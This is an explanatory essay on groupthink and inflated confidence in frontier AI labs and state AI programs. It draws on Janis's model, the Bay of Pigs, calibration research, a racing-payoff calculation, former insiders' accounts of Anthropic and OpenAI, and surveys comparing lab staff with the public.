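# Groupthink and Inflated Confidence in AI Programs

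## What groupthink is, and why confidence matters in a race for AI

Groupthink is a pattern of poor decision-making in which members of a close-knit group want so much to agree that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically. The Yale psychologist Irving Janis set out the idea in the early 1970s to explain how able, well-informed American officials had made some disastrous foreign policy decisions, and he revised it in 1982. Researchers have since applied it to juries, hockey teams, corporate fraud and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger (Rose, 2011, *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*).

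The same worry now applies to the organizations that build AI. Frontier labs are companies that train some of the world's most capable AI models. State AI programs are government efforts, civil or military, to build, acquire or direct advanced AI. Many of these organizations have a strong sense of mission, keep much of their work secret and compete with rivals. If leaders overrate their organization's prospects, they may decide to race when a more accurate view would have led them to cooperate or wait. Racing here means hurrying to take the lead and accepting more risk to do so.

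### Janis's model

Janis, in *Groupthink*, used the word for what happens when "concurrence-seeking becomes so dominant in a cohesive in-group" that members tend to stop weighing other courses of action realistically. Concurrence-seeking is the drive to agree. Janis argued that members hold back criticism mainly because they have made the group's norms their own, rather than because they are threatened. They go easy on a colleague's proposal even in their private thoughts, and come to believe in it. He thought a cohesive group could therefore hear less dissent, even though people who feel accepted by a group usually fear its punishments less. Agreeing also lets members keep up one another's morale and self-esteem under the strain of a grave decision, and hard criticism would undermine that support.

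The 1982 version of the model runs as a chain from conditions to outcome. It begins with the antecedents, the conditions that Janis held to produce groupthink. In Rose's summary these are:

- cohesion of the group;
- structural faults, namely insulation from outside views, a leader who promotes one option, the lack of a settled method for weighing choices, and members who are too alike;
- a provocative situation, such as high stress from an outside threat, or a temporary loss of self-esteem after a failure, an excessively hard task or a moral dilemma.

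Janis added to this list as he studied more cases. His 1972 book included only cohesion, insulation, a biased leader and a lack of method in making decisions. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) traces similarity of members and outside stress to his later study of the Watergate cover-up. Janis did not think cohesion alone was enough to cause groupthink. He thought a group with clear roles and a tradition of critical inquiry could probably make better decisions than any of its members working alone.

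Where the antecedents do their work, an observer should see some or all of eight symptoms, which Janis sorted into three types.

| Type | Symptom | What the members do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overestimation of the group | Illusion of invulnerability | Brush aside obvious dangers and take extraordinary risks |
| | Belief in the group's inherent morality | Leave the ethics of their choices unexamined |
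| Closed-mindedness | Collective rationalization | Explain away warnings and setbacks |
| | Stereotypes of outsiders | Treat rivals as too evil to bargain with, or too weak or stupid to respond |
| Pressure towards uniformity | Self-censorship | Keep misgivings to themselves and play them down |
| | Illusion of unanimity | Take silence for agreement |
| | Direct pressure on dissenters | Lean on anyone who voices a doubt |
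| | Self-appointed mindguards | Shield the leader and colleagues from unwelcome information |

A group with most of these symptoms tends to decide badly, and Janis listed seven defects in how it decides. The members consider only a few options, often two. They do not review their objectives or the values at stake. They do not examine the risks of the option they prefer, and they never reconsider the options they rejected early on. They make little effort to get information from experts. They focus on facts that support their choice and ignore the others. They make no contingency plan.

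A group affected by groupthink is unlikely to succeed, but it may be lucky, and a careful group may fail. A fiasco is therefore weak evidence of groupthink unless we know something about how the group reached its decision.

### The Bay of Pigs

Janis came to the idea during a Yale seminar on small groups. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, he had been reading about the American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961 and wondered why President John F. Kennedy and the able people around him had fallen for "such a stupid, patchwork plan." Historians dispute his account of the episode, and Turner and Pratkanis judge the evidence for the model as a whole equivocal in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (1998). But the invasion is still the easiest example for understanding the terms.

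On April 17, 1961, a brigade of about 1,400 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's south coast, to overthrow Fidel Castro. The CIA had recruited and trained them. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998), a teaching case from Harvard's Kennedy School, traces the decision from the first plans to the landing. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, and Richard Bissell, his deputy for plans, promoted the invasion. Kennedy, who had been in office for less than three months, considered it with Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, a new special assistant to the president, also attended the meetings.

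The plan needed an uprising because Kennedy had ruled out American troops and the brigade was far too small to defeat Castro's army. The Joint Chiefs wrote that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular revolt or substantial follow-on forces. There was little reason to expect a revolt. CIA analysts had repeatedly reported that Castro enjoyed massive popular support, and Bissell himself had found by the autumn of 1960 that Cuba had no true organized underground. Yet when Kennedy pressed him about this on March 29, Bissell maintained that one Cuban in four would give the landing "active support."

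Vague wording hid some of the doubt about the plan. A committee under General David Gray had studied it for the Joint Chiefs and was somewhat pessimistic, but the Chiefs' report to Kennedy gave it "a fair chance of ultimate success." Gray later explained that the committee had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good," but the new officials in the White House read it as an endorsement.

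The other comfort was that the men could escape to the mountains if the landing failed. This belief had some basis at first, because the planned landing site was Trinidad, a town near the Escambray range. In a memo of February 8, which the A-Mark Foundation excerpts, Bundy told Kennedy that Defense and the CIA thought the invaders would at worst get into the mountains. In March Kennedy asked for a quieter place, and the CIA moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, which has swamps around it and is eighty miles from the mountains. According to Bates and Rosenbloom, nobody pointed this out to the president, who was still telling Schlesinger on April 8 that the force could "melt into the mountains." Bissell told Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, that the odds of success were about two in three and that failure was almost impossible, because the men could always become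 guerrillas.

The brigade had not prepared for its fallback, guerrilla warfare. According to the CIA's *Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1961), the officers and original recruits, about 375 people, had received more than 13 weeks of guerrilla instruction, but the brigade never trained as a guerrilla force after the CIA organized it for a conventional landing. The planners and the brigade's leaders agreed not to discuss the fallback with anyone below battalion commander, to avoid "defeatist talk." A later CIA history called the assumptions about popular resistance and escape "disastrously mistaken." In Janis's terms, the group had failed to examine the risks of its preferred option and had no workable contingency plan.

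Several people saw the trouble coming. In February, Schlesinger warned in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy* that the world would attribute any action to the United States, however well disguised. He then said almost nothing at the planning meetings, and later reproached himself bitterly for it. His silence is Janis's main example of self-censorship. Chester Bowles, Rusk's deputy, learned of the plan when he stood in for Rusk at a meeting. In *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Bowles)* (1961), he told Rusk that he found it "profoundly disturbing." Janis calls Rusk a mindguard for failing to pass on to the group the objections of Bowles and two other officials. He calls Robert Kennedy another, for taking Schlesinger aside and telling him that the president had made up his mind and that Schlesinger should not push the matter further.

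The April 4 meeting is the closest example of the illusion of unanimity. Senator William Fulbright, whom Kennedy had invited, spoke against the invasion. Kennedy then polled his advisers without first opening the speech to discussion. In Bates and Rosenbloom's account, nobody voted no, not even several men who later claimed to have had serious doubts, and Kennedy did not call on Schlesinger.

The documents give a less clear picture than this. The State Department later published General Gray's notes on the meeting in the same volume as General Lemnitzer's *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1961). Gray recorded that Rusk "expressed opposition to the plan," though he wrote the notes on May 9, when everyone knew the landing had failed. The volume also contains the memo that Schlesinger wrote to Kennedy the morning after the meeting. Schlesinger opposed the landing,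 but thought that its risks only "slightly outweigh" those of calling it off.

Some of those who held back had reasons other than loyalty to a close group. Fulbright thought it would be rude to press the president. The Joint Chiefs regarded the operation as the CIA's business and didn't volunteer opinions. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, disliked the plan when he heard of it but called it "Kennedy's show." The episode is good evidence that widespread doubts can fail to affect a decision. It is weaker evidence for the cause Janis named, since rank and good manners would have produced much of the same silence.

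Janis's best argument that the group's way of working caused the Bay of Pigs failure is a comparison with the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy handled that crisis in October 1962 with essentially the same advisers, after changing how they deliberated, and Janis counted the result among the great successes of group decision-making. If the same people could both fail and succeed, their intelligence and character do not explain the difference.

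### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

Insulation, one of Janis's antecedents, covers two situations that call for different remedies. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018), a philosophical paper about social media and politics, distinguishes them. An epistemic bubble is a group that lacks relevant outside information because its sources happen to leave it out. People who get their news from friends, and choose friends who resemble them, will end up in one even if nobody intends it. An echo chamber is a group whose members have learned to distrust outside sources. They trust insiders a great deal and regard outsiders as unreliable or dishonest. They also share core beliefs that members must accept to belong, and these include reasons for the distrust.

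Exposure to the missing facts can burst a bubble. In an echo chamber, the same exposure may strengthen members' beliefs, because they already have an explanation for why outsiders would say such things. In an AI program, outside reviewers should therefore help staff who have never heard the objections, but could do nothing for staff who have come to believe that such reviewers do not understand the technology.

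Even a bubble inflates confidence. Agreement is normally a good reason to be surer of something, but Nguyen points out that it is a weaker reason when the people who agree are not independent. A second copy of the same newspaper, for example, adds no evidence that its headline is true. A subtler case is someone who believes in the Paleo diet and chooses trusted friends because they believe in it too. Even if each friend reached the view alone, their agreement counts for little because they were chosen for it. Likewise, when an organization hires people because they expect powerful AI soon, their agreement is little reason to be surer that it is coming soon.

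That is a selection effect, a difference between a group and the public that comes from who joins and who leaves rather than from anyone changing their mind. A group can come to hold an inflated belief in two other ways, even when everyone speaks freely. In group polarization, discussion tends to move a group further in the direction it already leaned. In motivated denial, people discount bad news because believing it would be painful.

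### Which belief, and inflated how?

To call a group overconfident is still ambiguous. In 2008 Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that psychologists had been using the one word for three different errors:

- **Overestimation** is thinking that one did better than one did. A student who believes she got five quiz questions right, and got three, has overestimated her score.
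- **Overplacement** is rating oneself or one's group too highly relative to rivals. The student who guesses that she came top, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself.
- **Overprecision** is being surer of a judgment than its accuracy warrants. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the length of the Nile, or some other quantity, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

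Overprecision is a failure of calibration, which is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 80 percent likely, about 80 percent of them happen.

The three errors often don't occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their performance but believe they did better than others. In one experiment that Moore and Healy cite, students were asked their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Their average answer was 6 percent, though the true average must be about 50 percent.

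Their explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they rely on their prior expectations, especially when judging others. Suppose a student expects everyone to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it proves very hard and everyone scores 2. She vaguely senses that it went badly and lowers her guess for herself to 3. She doesn't know how the others did, so she lowers her guess for them only to 4. She has overestimated her own score by one point and also placed herself one point below classmates who did equally well.

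Building frontier AI is very hard, and rivals hide much of what they do. If Moore and Healy's theory carries over to AI, people in a frontier program would overestimate their own progress but underestimate their position relative to rivals. A program whose leaders overrate its position would need another explanation, and groupthink is one candidate.

The beliefs that an AI program may inflate therefore need separate treatment. A belief about pace concerns how fast AI will advance. Dated forecasts test it, and it can be right or wrong for all programs at once. A belief about rank concerns whether the program will lead. Arithmetic can partly test it: if three rivals each put their chance of finishing first at 50 percent, the chances add up to 150 percent, so at least one has overplaced itself, though the sum doesn't show which. A belief about trustworthiness concerns whether the program is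 the safest one to lead. No date will settle it, and rankings don't measure it directly. It is the closest of the three to what Janis called belief in the group's inherent morality. A lab's staff could have an excellent record on pace and still be wrong about the other two, so a good forecasting record is little reason to trust them with the lead.

### Why a belief about rank can change the decision

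A small calculation shows how much a program's belief about its rank can affect its choice to race. Suppose that two programs compete for a prize worth 100. They can agree to share it and get a sure 50 each, or they can race, in which case the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. Suppose also that value grows as the square root of wealth, a common way to express that the second 50 is worth less than the first. Let *p* be the probability that a program assigns to winning the race.

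- Sharing is worth √50, or about 7.07.
- Racing is worth *p* × √100 + (1 − *p*) × √0, which is 10*p*.

Racing is better than sharing only if 10*p* exceeds 7.07, so *p* must be above about 0.71. A group whose members put their chances at 0.5 values the race at 5 and shares. If they convince one another that their chances are 0.8, they value it at 8 and race. If only their confidence has changed and the true chance is still 0.5, they have given up something worth 7.07 for something worth 5.

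At this threshold, two rivals will both prefer the race only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.41. Their true chances cannot add up to more than 1, so when both turn down an even split on these terms, at least one has overrated its chances.

A program's belief about its own trustworthiness affects the choice if racing could cause an accident that leaves even the winner with nothing. Let *d* be the chance of that accident, and suppose that sharing avoids it. Racing is then worth 10*p*(1 − *d*). A program that puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and the risk of an accident at 0.2 values racing at 6.4 and should share. If its leaders are convinced that they are unusually careful and put the risk at 0.05, they value racing at 7.6 and race. Overprecision affects the decision differently, because the formula uses only the estimates and not how firmly people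 hold them. A group that is too sure of its figures has less reason to seek an outside check before acting on them.

All this assumes that the programs can actually share the prize. If a program's leaders expect the rival to break any agreement and take the whole prize, holding back is worth nothing to them. Racing is then the better choice at *p* = 0.5, or even at 0.1, without any inflated confidence. Two programs may therefore be racing because they overrate themselves or only because they distrust each other, and an observer can't tell which just from seeing them race.

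## The case that AI programs are prone to overrate themselves

A lab that distrusts its rivals can have good reason to race even if it judges itself accurately. Shaya Zarkesh, an engineer who left Anthropic in the late summer of 2026, thinks this distrust may be inflated too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hired him in October 2024. He worked on training models to use computers and later led a team building research infrastructure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published in late November 2026 and updated on December 1, he argues that a lab whose staff believe it is the safest has an ongoing reason to think badly of its competitors.

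### How a belief in one's own safety could feed distrust

Zarkesh still thinks Anthropic's founders sincerely believed that the world would be better off if the people building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, understood its dangers and would make real sacrifices to avoid them. But if Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead becomes an altruistic act, and a compromise on safety that keeps it ahead becomes easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked letting Anthropic fall behind.

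He thinks this helps explain how the company's strategy changed. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. He writes that Anthropic now considers it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Along the way Anthropic removed a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

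Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier in large part by saying that it does not trust anyone else to lead. Zarkesh worries that this argument gives the company an incentive to keep assuming the worst about its rivals, and about OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, most of all. Anthropic's staff find it harder to defend their own acceleration on safety grounds when they see OpenAI more charitably.

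As an invented example, suppose a lab's leaders put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30 percent if their rival led, and 20 percent if they led themselves after a hurried race. On those estimates, they should race. But if the true figure for the rival is 15 percent, racing raises the danger from 15 percent to 20. The leaders judged their own lab correctly and overplaced it only because they underrated the rival.

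Zarkesh thinks the incentive also affects individuals. People who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm, and he found it "deeply unsettling" himself. This is motivated denial, though he calls it motivated reasoning. Intelligent, well-meaning colleagues who share the same biases do little to correct it. He had doubts about Anthropic while he worked there, but writes, "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left."

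Zarkesh's practical worry is that the labs will fail to agree on how to slow down. OpenAI had just published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which labs usually keep secret. He calls this an olive branch because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He accepts that OpenAI may expect to gain from a limit based on perplexity, and that perplexity is a very rough guide to the harm a model can do. But every possible limit is open to reasonable objections, and he doubts that Anthropic's staff could distinguish those objections from their wish to stay ahead. According to 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026), a Chinese account of the letter, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei then published a 4,033-word essay on pacing the frontier, with only one sentence about OpenAI's disclosure.

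Zarkesh is confident that Amodei cares deeply about the world, and he praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work with politicians on regulation and the precedents it set for safety and transparency. He also credits the company with making sacrifices recently by taking in external evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. 新智元 reports that he admires Amodei's foresight too, because many of the risks Anthropic warned about have since become real. But he complains that the company did not turn this foresight into goodwill among its peers.

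Amodei usually defends building frontier models as a "race to the top," in which the leading developer's safety advances spread to other companies. Zarkesh replies in IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you hoped to influence.

The letter is strongest as an account of how a belief could survive without good evidence, but it doesn't establish that the belief is false. People with an incentive to think a rival reckless can still be right, and Zarkesh says that Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI has historical reasons. After hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, AI safety people and journalists, he now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman. Those conversations may have corrected a bias or given him the outlook of a new circle.

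He is not the only former employee to describe this reasoning. The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's culture, and Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces long extracts from its article. One person who left in 2026 described the company's thinking this way: "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power."

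### Brundage's warning at OpenAI

Miles Brundage, another departing insider, used Janis's term "groupthink" two years before Zarkesh's letter. He left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, most recently as its senior adviser on AGI readiness. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, counted him among several safety researchers to leave. In a message quoted in Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*, Brundage told his colleagues that OpenAI "won't make the right decisions if we succumb to groupthink" and urged them to raise concerns inside the company.

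The sentence is conditional. Brundage was warning of a danger and did not say that OpenAI had already succumbed to it. His longer explanation, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, is mild. He wanted to be "less biased," because it is hard to be impartial about an organization when you work closely with its people every day. He thought some limits on what staff publish were reasonable, but they had become too much for him. He also recommended OpenAI as a place to work.

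Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He had already told the executives and the board where he saw gaps. This is poor evidence of a group that silences doubt. But he also had a strong sense that people come to feel that AGI is near more easily inside the industry. He couldn't say exactly why, since he thought the labs then had little that the public could not use. If he was right about that, private knowledge does not explain all of the insiders' conviction.

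### Janis's antecedents in the labs

Zarkesh and Brundage report what they saw and felt. Outsiders can make a rougher check by looking for Janis's antecedents of groupthink, several of which leave public evidence. Most of that evidence concerns Anthropic, which reporters examined closely before it went public in November 2026, and there is little about Google DeepMind, Meta or the Chinese labs.

Cohesion is the easiest to find. Palazzolo, in *The Cult of Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic has perhaps "the most ideologically devoted employee base" among model developers, and that some researchers call it "cultish." The company has more than 3,000 people, but its seven founders are a small group like those Janis studied. They include Amodei and his sister Daniela, and most had worked together at OpenAI. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026), drawing on the company's prospectus, reports that a single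 special share gives the founders control of 50.1 percent of the votes.

The best evidence of insulation comes from an August 2026 profile of Amodei in The Information, which Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) translates into Chinese. Hardly anyone the reporter interviewed could name an important influence on Amodei apart from his wife, his sister and the other founders. Some investors complained that he ignored even experienced technology leaders on serious threats to the company, such as its conflict with the Pentagon. The profile describes a "bunker" mentality that outsiders find hard to understand and that makes employees very loyal.

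Outsiders also have trouble getting information. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained that Anthropic had withheld logs of several cybersecurity incidents and had not fully answered most of his questions. Janis was concerned with whether outside views reach a group, but critics who cannot see what happened will have less to tell the people inside it.

However, Anthropic has let in external evaluators, and its staff almost certainly know what critics think. The chief executives of Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Palantir have criticized Amodei, directly or indirectly. The company is therefore unlikely to be an epistemic bubble. If Zarkesh is right about its attitude to rivals, it is closer to an echo chamber. But his own case fits a bubble better, because talking to outsiders changed his mind.

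**Similar members.** Anthropic selects for shared commitment. Every candidate has a culture interview that includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An Anthropic hiring manager called it "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview" in a text message seen by The Washington Post. Many early employees had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many people in the movement regard AI as a threat to human survival.

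The screening has not produced a uniform staff. According to Z Finance, some new employees expected a company of effective altruists and were surprised to find many ambitious researchers intent on building superintelligence. Amodei himself has reportedly worried that new hires are not there for the mission (Landymore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*). Rapid growth may be making employees' beliefs more varied. People who already share the company's beliefs may also choose to apply, which would make employees similar without any pressure to conform.

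**The leader promotes one view.** Amodei told a podcast that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on the company's culture (Fortune, 2026). He writes essays and long internal memos, and twice a month he gives a talk to all staff that employees jokingly call a "Dario Vision Quest." The Washington Post found that these writings and talks had established "a constellation of beliefs treated as obvious, urgent and righteous," including that AI superior to humans is inevitable and that the United States must limit China's AI development.

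The profile in The Information gives a small example of how Amodei handles advice. A director suggested improving AI's image with a campaign about its benefits, for instance in drug discovery. Amodei refused on the spot, saying that this time the issue was closer to human survival.

But a leader can have strong views without shutting down discussion. Amodei argues bluntly with staff as a peer on Anthropic's Slack, according to 新智元's *硅谷万亿AI帝国CEO，竟是双面“末日教主”！* (2026). He also leaves most day-to-day management to his sister. Janis objected to leaders who push their preferred option while the group is still deciding. Talks and essays show that Amodei has preferences and spreads them, but not whether he holds back in the meetings where the company's leaders make their largest decisions.

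A person who often talked to Anthropic's founders in the company's early days told The Information that opposition to OpenAI, and to Altman in particular, bound them together. The person described them as adults seriously saying that Altman would bring about the end of the world, and said this was a very productive rallying cry. Zarkesh calls the company's views of its competitors and of China "dogmatic and hawkish." The outside threat is partly real, however, because rivals are building the same technology. Some employees also tease Amodei for having "Sama derangement syndrome," after Altman's Twitter name, which suggests that they can see the fixation and feel free to laugh at it.

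**Weak procedures.** In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards, but later removed the firm commitment. 虎嗅网 reports that co-founder Jared Kaplan said stopping training would do no good. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of a harsher critique, whose author thinks Anthropic's governance is unlikely to hold up under pressure.

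Still, Anthropic has more written procedures than most groups that Janis studied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges its safety culture "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate)." The delayed training run shows that Anthropic sometimes chooses caution. The main worry is that its leaders can rewrite the procedures when following them would mean losing the lead.

The public record at Anthropic fits Janis's antecedents of groupthink fairly well, and outside threat and promotional leadership are the best supported. It fits his symptoms less well, because current employees do voice fears in public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs also signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow AI development.

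A believer in the groupthink view has a good answer to this. Fear of AI is part of the shared creed at Anthropic, so saying that AI may kill everyone is not dissent. Doubt about whether Anthropic makes matters better or worse by taking part would test the group. Zarkesh voiced that doubt publicly only after he left, and the former employees who spoke to The Washington Post asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

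### What the CERN case shows about the inference

An outsider who finds these conditions in a lab still has to decide what to conclude from them. Courts faced a similar problem when people sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create black holes that would swallow the Earth. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) asks how a judge who cannot follow the physics should weigh the physicists' assurances.

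Independent experts were scarce. Nearly 9,000 physicists were officially involved in CERN's experiments, and the laboratory boasted that half the world's particle physicists did research there. Johnson pointed out that every potential expert witness had a personal stake, either in a scientific career or in surviving a possible black hole. He proposed that judges examine the people and the work behind a safety assessment for defective theory, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, and bias and influence. Groupthink falls under bias and influence, and a judge could look for it without solving equations.

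The collider has run at record energies since 2010 without destroying the Earth. CERN's physicists had a shared mission, enormous sunk costs and few outside peers, yet they were right that it would not cause a disaster. This shows that a group can have many of the conditions for groupthink and still be correct. It does not prove that the physicists' reasoning was sound, because a one-in-a-hundred risk of disaster would usually have turned out the same way.

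Suppose that, before hearing from a group of experts, you think a project is 90 percent likely to be safe. A careful group would call a safe project safe 95 percent of the time and a dangerous one safe 10 percent of the time, so its assurance should raise your confidence to about 99 percent. A group prone to groupthink would also call a safe project safe 95 percent of the time, but it would call a dangerous one safe 80 percent of the time. Its assurance should raise your confidence only to about 91 percent.

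Discovering groupthink therefore removes most of the reassurance. You should now think the project about as dangerous as you did at the start, but not more so. Likewise, if a frontier lab's staff are prone to groupthink, outsiders should give little weight to their agreement that the lab is the safest, and look for evidence that does not depend on the staff's judgment.

CERN had such evidence. Cosmic rays have struck dense old stars called white dwarfs for billions of years, at energies higher than the collider's, and the stars have survived. That argument would have been just as strong even if everyone at CERN had been afraid to disagree. A lab that considers itself more trustworthy than its rivals has no comparable evidence.

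### Why the keenest builder may be the most mistaken

The winner's curse, a concept from auction economics, allows a bolder inference because it predicts the direction of the error. If several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain size, the one that most overestimates the oil tends to win and to pay too much. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the winner's curse and overconfidence among the distortions in the frontier AI industry, a young field with many venture-backed startups.

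Applied to AI, the reasoning is that the lab keenest to build is probably the one that most underestimates the risk. Suppose that the true chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent, and that each lab's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20 percent. The estimates are right on average. But with *n* labs making independent estimates, the lowest will average 20/(*n* + 1) percent:

- with one lab, 10 percent;
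- with four labs, 4 percent;
- with nine labs, 2 percent.

If the lab with the lowest estimate of the danger pushes hardest, the leader of the race will be badly overconfident even though no lab has silenced anyone. In practice, labs read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their errors are probably similar and the effect smaller. The calculation also assumes that every lab poses the same danger, but if one lab is safer, its low estimate may be correct.

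Trout proposes a carefully designed mandate that would make AI developers insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally through a specialized insurer that they own jointly. With its own money at stake, the insurer would have reason to assess the risk and demand precautions. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in the idea, though the company did not fund the research.

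Anthropic's Dario Amodei is one of the world's keenest builders of AI, yet he rates its overall danger higher than most of the field does, which fits poorly with this argument. He has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. In a 2022 survey cited by Fortune (2026), the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, or 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

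The winner's curse could still apply to Anthropic's leaders' estimate of how much safer the world would be with Anthropic in the lead. The company's decision to race depends on that estimate, whereas Amodei's figure covers what anyone's AI might do. Labs seldom put a number on this belief, and Zarkesh thinks it is the one his former colleagues have most reason to inflate.

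## The case that insiders are confident because they know more

Staff at a frontier lab may expect faster progress than outsiders do because they have better evidence. They use new models before the public does, they know which experiments worked, and many have seen progress continue after confident predictions that it was about to stall. Seismologists also hold unusual beliefs about earthquakes, and people generally attribute those beliefs to expertise rather than conformity.

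If insiders are confident because they know more, their forecasts of what will happen by a given date should come true more often than outsiders'. Outsiders should also move towards the insiders' opinion as labs release their models and the hidden evidence becomes public. If insiders had merely talked themselves into a belief, either could happen by luck, but there would be no particular reason to expect it to keep happening.

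### How each side explains the other

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about whether AI will come to do AI research. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and all took place in August and September 2025. The team invited 182 people. Of those who accepted, seven had written papers on the subject, eight came from relevant conference workshops, and ten came through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics, and the rest came from nonprofits and other companies.

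Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. The academics were more divided. Several thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough, though one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

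A former lab researcher said insiders are confident because of first-hand experience. They remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and they remember arguments against further progress that "just turned out to be false." Other explanations had nothing to do with evidence. Participants at the labs described a selection effect, in which "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. More skeptical participants pointed out that labs answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate.

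The interviews also contain signs of conformity in universities. A professor said of academic culture that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." A PhD student thought anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement by AI, risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot." Lab staff, by contrast, said their leaders raise the subject themselves and encourage discussion. This offers only limited reassurance about conformity in the labs, because staff don't need courage to discuss a possibility their leaders already take seriously.

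The argument from failed objections is a good one. If critics have been wrong ten times, it is reasonable to discount their eleventh objection somewhat. But the belief that critics are always wrong also turns a bubble into an echo chamber. Lab staff may also remember failed objections better than ones that held up.

Some of the insiders' confidence doesn't depend on private knowledge. One lab researcher planned on the assumption that the length of the software tasks AI can complete would double about every four months, reaching 40 hours after perhaps five more doublings, around the spring of 2027. The data came from METR, a nonprofit that publishes its measurements, so any academic could have made the same projection. When Brundage left OpenAI, he likewise thought the labs had little that the public could not use.

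Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models in-house once they can do AI research, and only a fifth expected a public release. If that half is right, outsiders will have less and less evidence to judge from.

The study cannot show how common these views are. Only 14 percent of the people invited took part. Some of the contacts came through the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars Program, which trains AI safety researchers and funded the study. People who take self-improving AI seriously were probably more willing to spend an hour talking about it.

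### Anthropic's staff and the American public

A much larger comparison comes from Anthropic. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked the company's staff and American adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. The two groups gave very different answers about 2030.

| Expectation for 2030 | US adults | Anthropic staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
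| AI will be able to do at least 80% of one's current work | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of one's working time that AI could cover | 28% of workers' time | 75% |
| US unemployment, as most of the group expect it | About 8% or lower | Above 12% |
| Median growth in US GDP that the answers imply | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The growth figures come from running each person's answers through Anthropic's economic model. According to IT之家, American GDP grew by 2.2 percent in the previous year, so even the public's answers imply much faster growth. The model may overestimate growth, and the difference between the two groups is more informative than either figure.

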